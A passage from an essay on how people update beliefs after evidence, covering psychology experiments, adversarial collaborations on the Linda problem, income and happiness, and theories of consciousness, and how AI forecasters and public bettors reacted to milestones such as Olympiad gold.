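The model's predicted changes may be too large, because it assumes that the repeat study tested exactly the same effect as the original, which a careful reader might doubt. McDiarmid therefore looked separately at the cases in which people gave the repeat study the highest possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original. In those cases, confidence fell to 17% among people who should have lost it, closer to the model's 4%, and rose to 83% among those who should have gained it, compared with the model's 98%. Doubts about the repeat studies therefore probably explain some of the shortfall, but not all of it.

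McDiarmid found little sign of the defences that Tetlock recorded. Psychologists who had believed strongly in a finding could have turned against the methods of the study that undermined it. Many had rated those methods before knowing the result, so McDiarmid could check whether they changed their minds afterwards, and found at most a trace of this. People who wanted a finding to hold up lost more confidence than others when it failed, apparently because they had started more confident. Among people with the same starting belief, final confidence was slightly higher, by about 2 points, for each step on a five-point scale of how much they wanted the finding to hold up.

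Psychologists who considered themselves experts on bias did no better than the rest, while those who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility updated a little more. McDiarmid also warns that many participants could have guessed what the study was about. Some may have updated more than they otherwise would have to avoid seeming stubborn.

### Imagined evidence seems weaker

An experiment in which participants had no reason to be stubborn offers one possible explanation for why people move further than they predicted. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) told 450 people in Britain that a computer had picked one of two bags, A or B, with equal chances, and would draw a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag contained. They gave the probability that the computer had picked each bag, and more accurate answers gave them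 a better chance of winning a £2 bonus.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 150. The first group saw the color of the ball before answering. The second answered before seeing it, saying what they would believe if the ball was blue and if it was orange. The third also answered beforehand, but about only one color. Each person did this ten times with different mixtures of balls.

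People who saw the ball first were off by 7.2 percentage points on average. Those who answered beforehand for both colors were off by 2.4 points more, and those who answered beforehand for only one color were off by 4 points more. All three groups erred mostly by treating the evidence as weaker than it was, and people who imagined a single color discounted it the most.

Ruth is in a similar position, since a finished pilot bore should move her from 50% to 90%. If she discounted evidence as much as the average participant who had seen the ball, she would end up at about 84%. If she discounted it as much as those who imagined one color, she would predict moving to only about 80%. In 2030 she would then move further than she had predicted, as the psychologists did.

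Aina and colleagues compared different people, so they couldn't tell whether any one person departed from an earlier statement, but they did measure how consistent people were with themselves. Participants saw some problems twice, with the contents of the bags swapped and a different total number of balls. Their answers to these equivalent problems differed by 12 points on average, with a median difference of 5. Participants gave both answers within a session of about 24 minutes, and they had nothing to forget and no pride at stake.

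Thinking about both colors helped only when the two were equally strong evidence. For example, if bag A is 85% blue and bag B is 15% blue, a blue ball favors A exactly as much as an orange ball favors B. With mixtures like this, people who answered for both colors before seeing a ball did about as well as people who had seen it.

The advantage disappeared when the mixtures were lopsided. Suppose bag A is 30% blue and bag B is 95% blue. A blue ball should make someone 76% sure of B, while an orange ball should make them 93% sure of A. In about one in seven answers to lopsided problems, people who considered both colors gave the same number for each, as if the two results were equally informative. These answers accounted for all of the increase in error as the mixtures became more lopsided.

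Many proposed cruxes about AI are lopsided in this way. A red flag might have a 10% chance of occurring on one view and a 1% chance on another. Seeing it would multiply the odds in favor of the first view by 10, but not seeing it would multiply them by about 0.91. The experiment suggests that people will find it hard to say in advance how much each outcome should change their beliefs, even if they consider both.

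Aina and colleagues surveyed 38 expert economists before running the experiment, and almost none expected this result. Fourteen expected people to be more accurate when they answered beforehand, 23 expected no difference, and one expected them to be less accurate.

The finding by Aina and colleagues also complicates a method for detecting wishful thinking. Kozakiewicz (2022) and Lilley and Wheaton (2024) both use reactions to hypothetical evidence to isolate the effect of people's motives. But Aina and colleagues found a gap between what people say beforehand and what they believe afterwards even with colored balls, which nobody has feelings about. Such a gap therefore doesn't prove that people are protecting a favorite view.

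### Why political experts look worse than psychologists

Some of the contrast comes from holding the two groups to different standards. Sam's probabilities for the tunnel imply that a finished bore should move Sam from 10% to 50%. Suppose Sam doesn't work this out and predicts ending up at 30%. If Sam is at 30% in 2031, the prediction was correct, but Sam has made only half of the required update. Tetlock would have counted this as a large shortfall, and McDiarmid as a successful prediction.

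The evidence was also clearer in psychology. A repeat study gives an estimate of the same quantity people were asked about, with a measure of its precision. The summaries listed the known differences from the original experiment, both before and after the results. Vera, by contrast, has to decide what a lost referendum means for a theory about the whole course of Quebec's politics, and she can't tell from the result how much a near miss should count. Most of the defences depend on this kind of ambiguity, and it's hard to explain away the result of a 7,000-person study as only a matter of timing.

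What people had at stake probably mattered too, although neither project varied it. The psychologists were mostly judging other people's findings, for gift cards worth $30 in total. Tetlock's experts were defending ideas that they used to understand their own field. Hedgehogs used one idea for nearly everything, so giving it up would have meant changing their minds about much more than a referendum. Neither group had to admit mistakes in public, unlike people who publish AI forecasts under their own names. The research described here can't show whether an audience makes those forecasters more stubborn or more careful.

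The effects of time and memory are harder to judge. The psychologists' predictions held up after more than a year without a reminder, so the psychologists weren't just copying their old answers. A reminder would correct memory errors like those of Tetlock's experts, but it might also push people to repeat an old number to be consistent, even if they had since learned something that should change it. None of these studies compared people who had been reminded of their earlier answers with people who hadn't.

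Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, propose that rival schools of thought negotiate commitments about how they will update, and keep scorecards that reward people for honoring them. For that to work, each person would need to record the probability they expect to hold after seeing the evidence, as well as the probabilities needed to calculate what Bayes's rule requires. If Sam predicts 30% but the calculation gives 50%, Ruth can ask about the difference before either of them knows whether the bore will be finished.

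The scorecard should also allow for ordinary inconsistency. If the same person's estimates can differ by 12 points on a problem about a bag of colored balls, Sam could promise to move to 50% and end up at 42% without trying to avoid the update. Inconsistency would be a less plausible explanation if Sam stayed at 10%.

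## Do rival scientists converge after a test they agreed on?

When a forecast failed, Tetlock's political experts could decide for themselves what the failure meant. Scientists in an adversarial collaboration have to discuss this with their opponents before anyone sees the results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up an early set of rules for these projects. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried them on a dispute of their own and then revised them. In shortened form, they recommend:

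1. Propose joint research instead of writing a critique. If the differences are deep, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
2. Design the first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can misremember it.
3. Expect the first study to be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
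4. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
5. Publish a single article. People who still disagree write separate discussions, at a length agreed in advance.
6. Work quickly, because delays breed discord.

Mellers and colleagues thought the method was new. Four months later, an *Erratum* (2001) corrected this, after Edwin Locke told them he had worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same method for its 2023 study of AI risk.

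### The argument about Linda

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda as 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most people judged her more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled their picture of a feminist bank teller.

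Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if people estimated numbers instead of probabilities, as long as they understood the question. "Bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone who is either, just as "friends and colleagues" at a party needn't be both. He and Kahneman agreed to test replacing "and" with "and are", which Hertwig considered less ambiguous. He predicted that the new wording would remove the mistake, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

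Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and different participants judged different descriptions. The table gives their average estimates.

| | Bank tellers | Both, with "and" | Both, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one other group to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2: no other groups | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
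| Experiment 3: five other groups, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's view. Hertwig then proposed removing the other group, high school teachers, and the mistake disappeared when the question used the wording "and are". Kahneman proposed adding five groups, and the mistake returned. Each got the result he wanted from the experiment he had proposed, but neither had expected the other groups to matter so much.

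Hertwig and Kahneman each conceded something but still disagreed at the end of the project. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the habit he had described. But Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had ruled out Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it accounted well for the second and might still play a subtler part in the others. Mellers and colleagues didn't consider this a failure, because they thought a collaboration should be judged by whether it produces surprising results and new hypotheses to test.

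Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) gave onlookers a clearer answer when they repeated part of the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Participants made the mistake about Linda but not about a second character, James, and the researchers found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

### Money and happiness

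Kahneman had more success in a later dispute. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. They used more than 450,000 responses to yes-or-no questions about feelings the day before, such as whether people had smiled a lot. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau. He had asked 33,391 employed American adults to rate their feelings on a continuous scale several times a day on their phones. Average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 added about as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000.

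Kahneman and Killingsworth worked on the conflict together, again with Mellers as the go-between. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes what they agreed on before the new analysis. They accepted that both studies had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's measure was more sensitive. Kahneman therefore accepted that average happiness keeps rising with income, and Killingsworth accepted that the plateau was real and should appear in any adequate study, including his own. They needed an explanation that allowed for both findings.

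The joint team hypothesized that the plateau exists only among an unhappy minority. The hypothesis could easily have failed, because they also specified where the plateau should start. Kahneman and Deaton's threshold was at most $97,000 after adjusting for inflation, so the team looked for a change at $100,000 in Killingsworth's data.

They ranked people by happiness among others with similar incomes, then compared people at the same rank across incomes. Among people less happy than 85% of others with similar incomes, happiness rose with income up to $100,000. Above that, the slope was less than a fifth as steep and statistically indistinguishable from flat. Near the middle of the ranking, happiness rose at about the same rate below and above $100,000. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000, which nobody had predicted. The evidence for this faster rise (p = .023) was much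 weaker than for the plateau (p = .0002). The changes in slope among the least happy and happiest people roughly cancel out in the average, which is why Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

Kahneman and Deaton missed the rise in happiness with income among happier people because their questions could barely separate the fairly happy from the very happy. People with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum for positive feelings, which left little room for higher scores. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a memory test that nearly all healthy people pass, which can detect dementia but can't rank healthy people by memory. Kahneman and Deaton had really measured unhappiness, and if they had called it that, they might have limited their conclusion to unhappy people.

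Both men could accept this because each kept his data and gave up only the assumption that one pattern fitted everyone. They also traced both errors to standard practice, so neither had to admit to carelessness. But Deaton took no part, and the article includes a warning not to assume that he endorses it. The stakes were also fairly low, since median happiness differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

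### Two theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers have a particular need for jointly designed tests. Mudrik (2025) cites research showing that a study's methods predict which theory it will support, whatever the result. In 2018, researchers began planning a joint test of two theories, according to The New York Times (2025). In global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it to the rest. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. IIT's defenders think the relevant network is probably toward the back of the brain.

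The group became the Cogitate Consortium. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the competing predictions in its protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown clearly for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. For the two kinds of scan, they adjusted their methods on a third of the usable data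 and ran the final tests on the rest.

| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front. **Found** | At the front as well. **Found for the type of image, mostly not for its orientation** |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. **Found, at 25 of 657 electrodes** | The front responds when the image appears and again when it disappears. **Second response missing at all 655 electrodes** |
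| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts. **Not found** | Front and back, briefly. **Not found with the agreed measure, but found with a second one** |

The criteria were lenient because a theory could often pass if its prediction held for just one feature of the images. IIT passed the second test even though signals about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while participants could still see which way the face was turned.

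Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing synchronization as the most direct challenge to IIT and the missing second response as the most serious challenge to the workspace theory. The missing second response is harder to blame on the equipment, because the front of the brain responded strongly when the same images appeared, and electrodes elsewhere picked up responses when they disappeared. For IIT's synchronization test, the researchers had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

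IIT's defenders counted the first two results in their favor and suggested that sparse electrodes had probably caused the third. They objected that the final analysis used a looser rule for choosing electrodes than the one both sides had registered. They also suggested that the synchronization might occur at lower frequencies. The consortium found some there, but it lasted less than three quarters of a second and was mostly a by-product of the brain's first response to the image. It therefore didn't support the prediction that synchronization would last.

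In their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, the workspace theory's defenders emphasize that the front of the brain responded within the predicted time after an image appeared, even when the image didn't matter for the task. They add that the study couldn't test their most central predictions, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every image was clearly visible. That's true, but they knew it when they agreed to the design. The consortium had chosen clear images so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

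*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further planned test of the same two theories, in monkeys and mice. It gives no strong prediction from the workspace theory about what happens when an image disappears. This may not be a retreat, since the researchers could have settled the animal predictions before they saw the human results.

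### A draw and a quarrel

Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Scientific American called the result effectively a draw. A draw between two theories can still be informative. Suppose an onlooker thinks each theory has a 40% chance of being right, with a 20% chance that both are wrong. Each theory makes one main prediction, which has a 20% chance of failing if the theory is right and a 60% chance if it's wrong. If both predictions fail, the onlooker should lower the chance that each theory is right to 29% and raise the chance that both are wrong to 43%.

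In 2023, a few months after the consortium released its first results, more than 100 academics signed a public letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They thought the label should apply until researchers could test the whole theory, not just selected parts. The New York Times reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist associated with a rival family of theories, had also given the consortium's study a negative review. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, assessed the charge and looked for lessons the field could learn from the dispute.

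The critics' objection to the test has some merit. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only where and when each theory's proposed process happens in the brain, not its mathematical or computational core. Defenders can therefore revise the claims about the brain and keep the rest. But this is also true of the workspace theory, so it isn't enough reason to call only IIT unscientific.

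In 1998, Christof Koch, who works on IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. He publicly conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* describes the consortium's results as support for that decision. The concession didn't settle much, because the bet was about what the field would discover, and Koch could lose it without giving up IIT.

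### Saying in advance how much a result should count

Cogitate's parties had agreed on what would challenge each theory, but not on how much a challenge should lower confidence in it. Another consortium, INTREPID, is trying to fix this. It is testing IIT against two other theories. The leading defenders of all three have also written a joint comparison, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025).

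One of those theories is based on active inference, the idea that people reduce their uncertainty by choosing what to look at or attend to. Its defenders think that what someone is conscious of can change only through this kind of activity. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses a moving pattern to make a stationary target vanish from awareness. Participants then either move their eyes to where the target was, or keep their eyes still while the researchers move the display to give the eye the same input. The theory's defenders are confident that participants will see the target again sooner if they move their eyes. Defenders of the other two theories predict the same result or no difference, and are less confident.

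All of them registered their confidence along with their predictions. The consortium will use these numbers in a Bayesian adversarial collaboration, which scores each theory across all the experiments. As a simplified example, suppose the faster reappearance has a 90% chance under active inference and a 55% chance under IIT. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 in favor of active inference. If it doesn't, the ratio is 4.5 in favor of IIT, because that result had a 10% chance under active inference and a 45% chance under IIT. A theory that makes a confident prediction therefore loses more support if the prediction fails than it gains if the prediction comes true.

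Theorists can avoid being badly wrong by giving every result a probability of about 50%, but then no result can strongly support their theory. The consortium designed different experiments around different theories so that each theory's supporters could make a risky prediction. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes an experiment built around integrated information theory (IIT), whose defenders predict that differences in the brain's connections will distort how people see space.

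Registering confidence in each prediction beforehand would have helped after Cogitate. If the workspace theory's defenders had given the second response a 90% chance, they could still have explained its absence, but they would have had trouble calling the response a minor prediction. But the scores don't commit anyone to a particular belief. Someone who starts at 20 to 1 against active inference would still be at about 12 to 1 against it after a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in its favor. To reach conditional consensus, the rivals would also have to write down their starting odds and agree to update them by the combined ratio.

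INTREPID was still collecting data when Robinson and colleagues published their protocol in December 2025, and Cogitate's sister projects seem to have published no results yet. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) questions whether the approach can cover the whole field, since there are more than two dozen theories and each project takes years to test two or three. It also argues that scientists normally revise their theories in response to new evidence, so even an expensive test may not eliminate any of them.

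### Why only the income dispute ended

Kahneman and Killingsworth disagreed about the shape of a curve, which the data they reanalyzed showed directly, and neither had a deeper theory to fall back on. Hertwig and Kahneman had explanations that were more general than any one phrase about bank tellers, so each could treat an awkward result as a special case. In the consciousness dispute, the test did not affect the core of either theory.

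Both sides of the income dispute could also be mostly right, because a plateau among unhappy people is compatible with a rising average. Consciousness researchers can't compromise so easily. If the front of the brain has to broadcast an image before anyone can experience it, then IIT's defenders are wrong to believe that the back of the brain is enough by itself. Kahneman and Killingsworth couldn't have been certain that a compromise would fit the data, and they say they were lucky. But they had agreed beforehand that both findings were real, so they looked for a compromise from the start. There is less reason to expect one when people collaborate to find out which of them is wrong.

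Nautilus reports that theorists seldom change their minds after such tests, though Kahneman thought onlookers might. Some onlookers do seem to have changed theirs. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, treats the Cogitate results as a problem for both theories and an even bigger one for the way researchers measure consciousness. But published reactions are a poor guide to what the field believes, because people with strong views are the most likely to write papers and sign letters. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study, mostly onlookers, did lose confidence in a finding when a repeat experiment went against it. McDiarmid could measure this only because he had asked for their beliefs beforehand. A consortium could do the same with a few hundred neuroscientists before releasing its results, with very little effort compared with seven years of research.

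## Did forecasters converge when AI milestones arrived?

In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely various threats were to wipe out humanity, and what AI and other technologies would achieve. Some of the shorter-term forecasts have now reached their deadlines, as have several public bets about AI from around the same time. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but people who were wrong about the near future have had a chance to reconsider their longer-term forecasts.

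### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Institute, participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said their teams would write explanations meant to change other people's views "in the right direction".

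*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave people a reason to share good arguments. But the accuracy prizes couldn't apply to human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive them, and that was the question on which the two groups differed most.

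Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move AI experts or superforecasters toward the other group's view. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Unfamiliar arguments and too little time were probably not the main reasons that experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had thought the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should lead them to similar answers, suggested both reasons in *The Extinction Tournament*. His guess was reasonable, since he thought many participants were meeting the arguments for the first time and they had only a couple of months to cover AI and a dozen other questions. In the 2023 follow-up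 by Rosenberg and colleagues, people concentrated on AI and learned to summarize each other's arguments well, yet the worried group's median only fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

### What they got wrong about AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four questions were about AI's results on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians). The table shows the probability that experts and superforecasters had each given to what happened, and the last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

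| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The median expert had expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), systems from the two companies reached it in July 2025.

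An onlooker who had trusted the two groups equally should have raised their confidence in the experts from 50% to 79% after the Olympiad result. If all four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, and the onlooker would be almost certain that the experts understood AI progress better. But test scores tend to rise together, so the right level of confidence is somewhere between the two.

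Giving the experts more weight still makes surprisingly little difference to the estimated probability of extinction. An onlooker who weighted the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% equally would have started at 1.7%. Putting 79% of the weight on the experts would raise the estimate to 2.4%, and trusting them completely would raise it only to 3%. The superforecasters themselves could in principle have moved much further in relative terms, since 2.4% is about six times their estimate of 0.38%.

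The calculation also assumes that whoever is better at forecasting test scores is better at forecasting extinction. To look for such a connection, the Institute compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. That isn't strong evidence against a connection, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, and someone could be good at forecasting those and bad at forecasting AI.

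Superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did better on two climate technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which helped their accuracy on climate technology and hurt it on AI. If they learned anything from the AI results, it may have been that AI is an exception and that expecting less change usually works.

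Two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was better than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation.

When AI progress surprises two groups of forecasters, their forecasts can move further apart if only one group corrects its mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier set of AI forecasts that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, meaning their probabilities more closely matched how often things happened, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

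An individual's forecast can miss by just as much. Steinhardt asked Alexander Wei, then his doctoral student, to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) quotes Wei recalling this forecast in July 2025, while announcing that OpenAI's model had reached gold-medal level at the IMO.

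The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, and nobody seems to have asked them since whether these results changed their estimates of extinction risk. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and a yes should be more informative than the Olympiad result. Experts put the chance of a yes at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, so a yes would favor the experts by a ratio of 9, while a no would favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.09.

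### A bet on Olympiad gold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, also bet on the Olympiad, staking their credibility but no money. They had argued in 2021 about how abruptly AI would improve, with Yudkowsky expecting more abrupt jumps, and Olympiad gold was a concrete question on which they gave different probabilities. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in February 2022. The bet was on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be capable of winning gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, later treated as exactly 16%.

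Unusually for a bet, Christiano also wrote down how losing would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI's abilities increase very quickly, from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would not change either probability.

He gave AI an 8% chance of succeeding, and success would have raised his forecast for transformative AI from 25% to 40%. To be consistent, he should have lowered it to 23.7% if AI failed, though he didn't mention that figure. He was therefore 92% sure that the bet would barely change his forecast. People find lopsided cruxes like this hard to think about beforehand.

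The contest result didn't quite meet the condition Christiano had in mind for the full update. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Christiano had said that his update would be "somewhat more limited" if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. Both were true, since no AI had won gold before 2025 and the winning systems failed to solve that year's hardest problem. He had therefore committed to raising his probability of transformative AI by less than 15 percentage points, but he never said how much less.

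Traders on the forecasting platform Manifold also disagreed about whether a new model would count if it solved the previous year's contest problems. In the comments on the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano replied that by then he would consider only the 2025 contest, and only an AI built before it. The market resolved to yes on 9 December 2025, after Christiano confirmed the outcome. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he made the updates he had promised.

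The bet should not move an onlooker very far between the two men's views. The likelihood ratio is 16% divided by 8%, or 2:

- Someone who trusted them equally before the result should now put 67% on Yudkowsky and 33% on Christiano.
- Someone who had put 10% on Yudkowsky should now put 18% on him.
- If AI had missed gold in all four years, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favor. Someone who trusted them equally would have moved to 52% on Christiano.

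Even a ratio of 2 is probably too high, because each man had thought about the Olympiad for only a few hours and his number didn't necessarily follow from his whole view of AI. One commenter proposed giving Yudkowsky only 1.05 times as much weight, which would move an evenly divided onlooker to 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He also thought the result was little evidence about deep facts of intelligence or about whether progress is continuous where many people are competing, since hardly anyone had been working on theorem proving. Other questions would have been better tests, but the two men couldn't find one on which they clearly disagreed.

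Yudkowsky and Christiano also failed to find a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, which would have let him take the bigger risk. Yudkowsky named some of Christiano's expectations that sounded odd to him, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ended the world. A bet on that was hard to write because Yudkowsky could win only when the end was already close. Christiano said of the general problem that worldviews don't usually get "falsified so much as modestly undermined".

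Much of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability was available before models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* (2025) points out that one of Google's models had solved a medium-hard problem from a similar American contest in May, and that older models had come close. Winning gold required roughly the abilities that AI already had. Anyone who had followed this should have updated in the spring, which would have left little to update on in July. An update promised for one date can therefore happen earlier, in small steps that nobody records.

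### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist who likes to bet on his opinions, gave ChatGPT a D on one of his labor economics exams. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) argued that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what is promised, and called enthusiasm for AI close to mass hysteria. He bet the researcher Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan would grade the exams, but if Barnett thought the grading unfair, another economist could throw out an exam.

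Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He didn't concede the bet, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

Caplan had greatly changed his mind about exams. He recalled that he wouldn't have been surprised by an even mix of As and Bs in 2029. If each of six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, Barnett would have had an 11% chance of winning the bet, so Caplan would have been 89% confident of winning. He may have misremembered, but he certainly hadn't expected his confidence to fall to 10–15% by the spring. He also wondered whether the exam had leaked into GPT-4's training data, so he gave GPT-4 a new exam from a new course, and it got the top score. "This is the real deal,"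 Caplan (2023) concluded in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

Caplan's view of AI's economic effects changed much less, if at all. That July, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan (2023) admitted that Barnett would probably win the exam bet and offered him another. Barnett wins the new bet if the world economy grows by more than 30% over its previous peak in any year before 2043. Caplan staked shares worth $2,000 against Barnett's $500. Later he bet Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, $5,000 to $1,000 that the world economy would neither quadruple nor halve from its 2024 level by the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan compares AI to electricity and the internet, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and expects its effects to take decades.

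These stakes show only that Caplan gives the first outcome less than a 20% chance and the second less than about 17%. His estimate might have risen from 1% to 10%, and the odds would not show it.

He can defend keeping his view of the economy. He thinks that growth depends on building permits, resources and regulators, and a machine's skill at economics exams is hardly evidence about those. But part of his original case was the poor record of new technologies in general, and he had accepted that this argument failed him on GPT-4. In July he reached a similar conclusion without it, relying instead on the bottlenecks and on a maxim of Kahneman's he had also used in January: nothing is as important as you think it is while you are thinking about it. He hadn't said in January what losing would mean for his view of the economy, so it's hard to accuse him of breaking a promise.

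### Alexander's pictures

Scott Alexander's bet began with a disagreement about how hard it would be to fix the mistakes in AI pictures. In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but it would put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Alexander expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought the problems were fundamental, because AI had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving them would take something close to full human intelligence.

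Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet that followed. He and Vitor chose five descriptions, including an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one picture was right in every detail. If they couldn't agree, the writer Gwern would judge.

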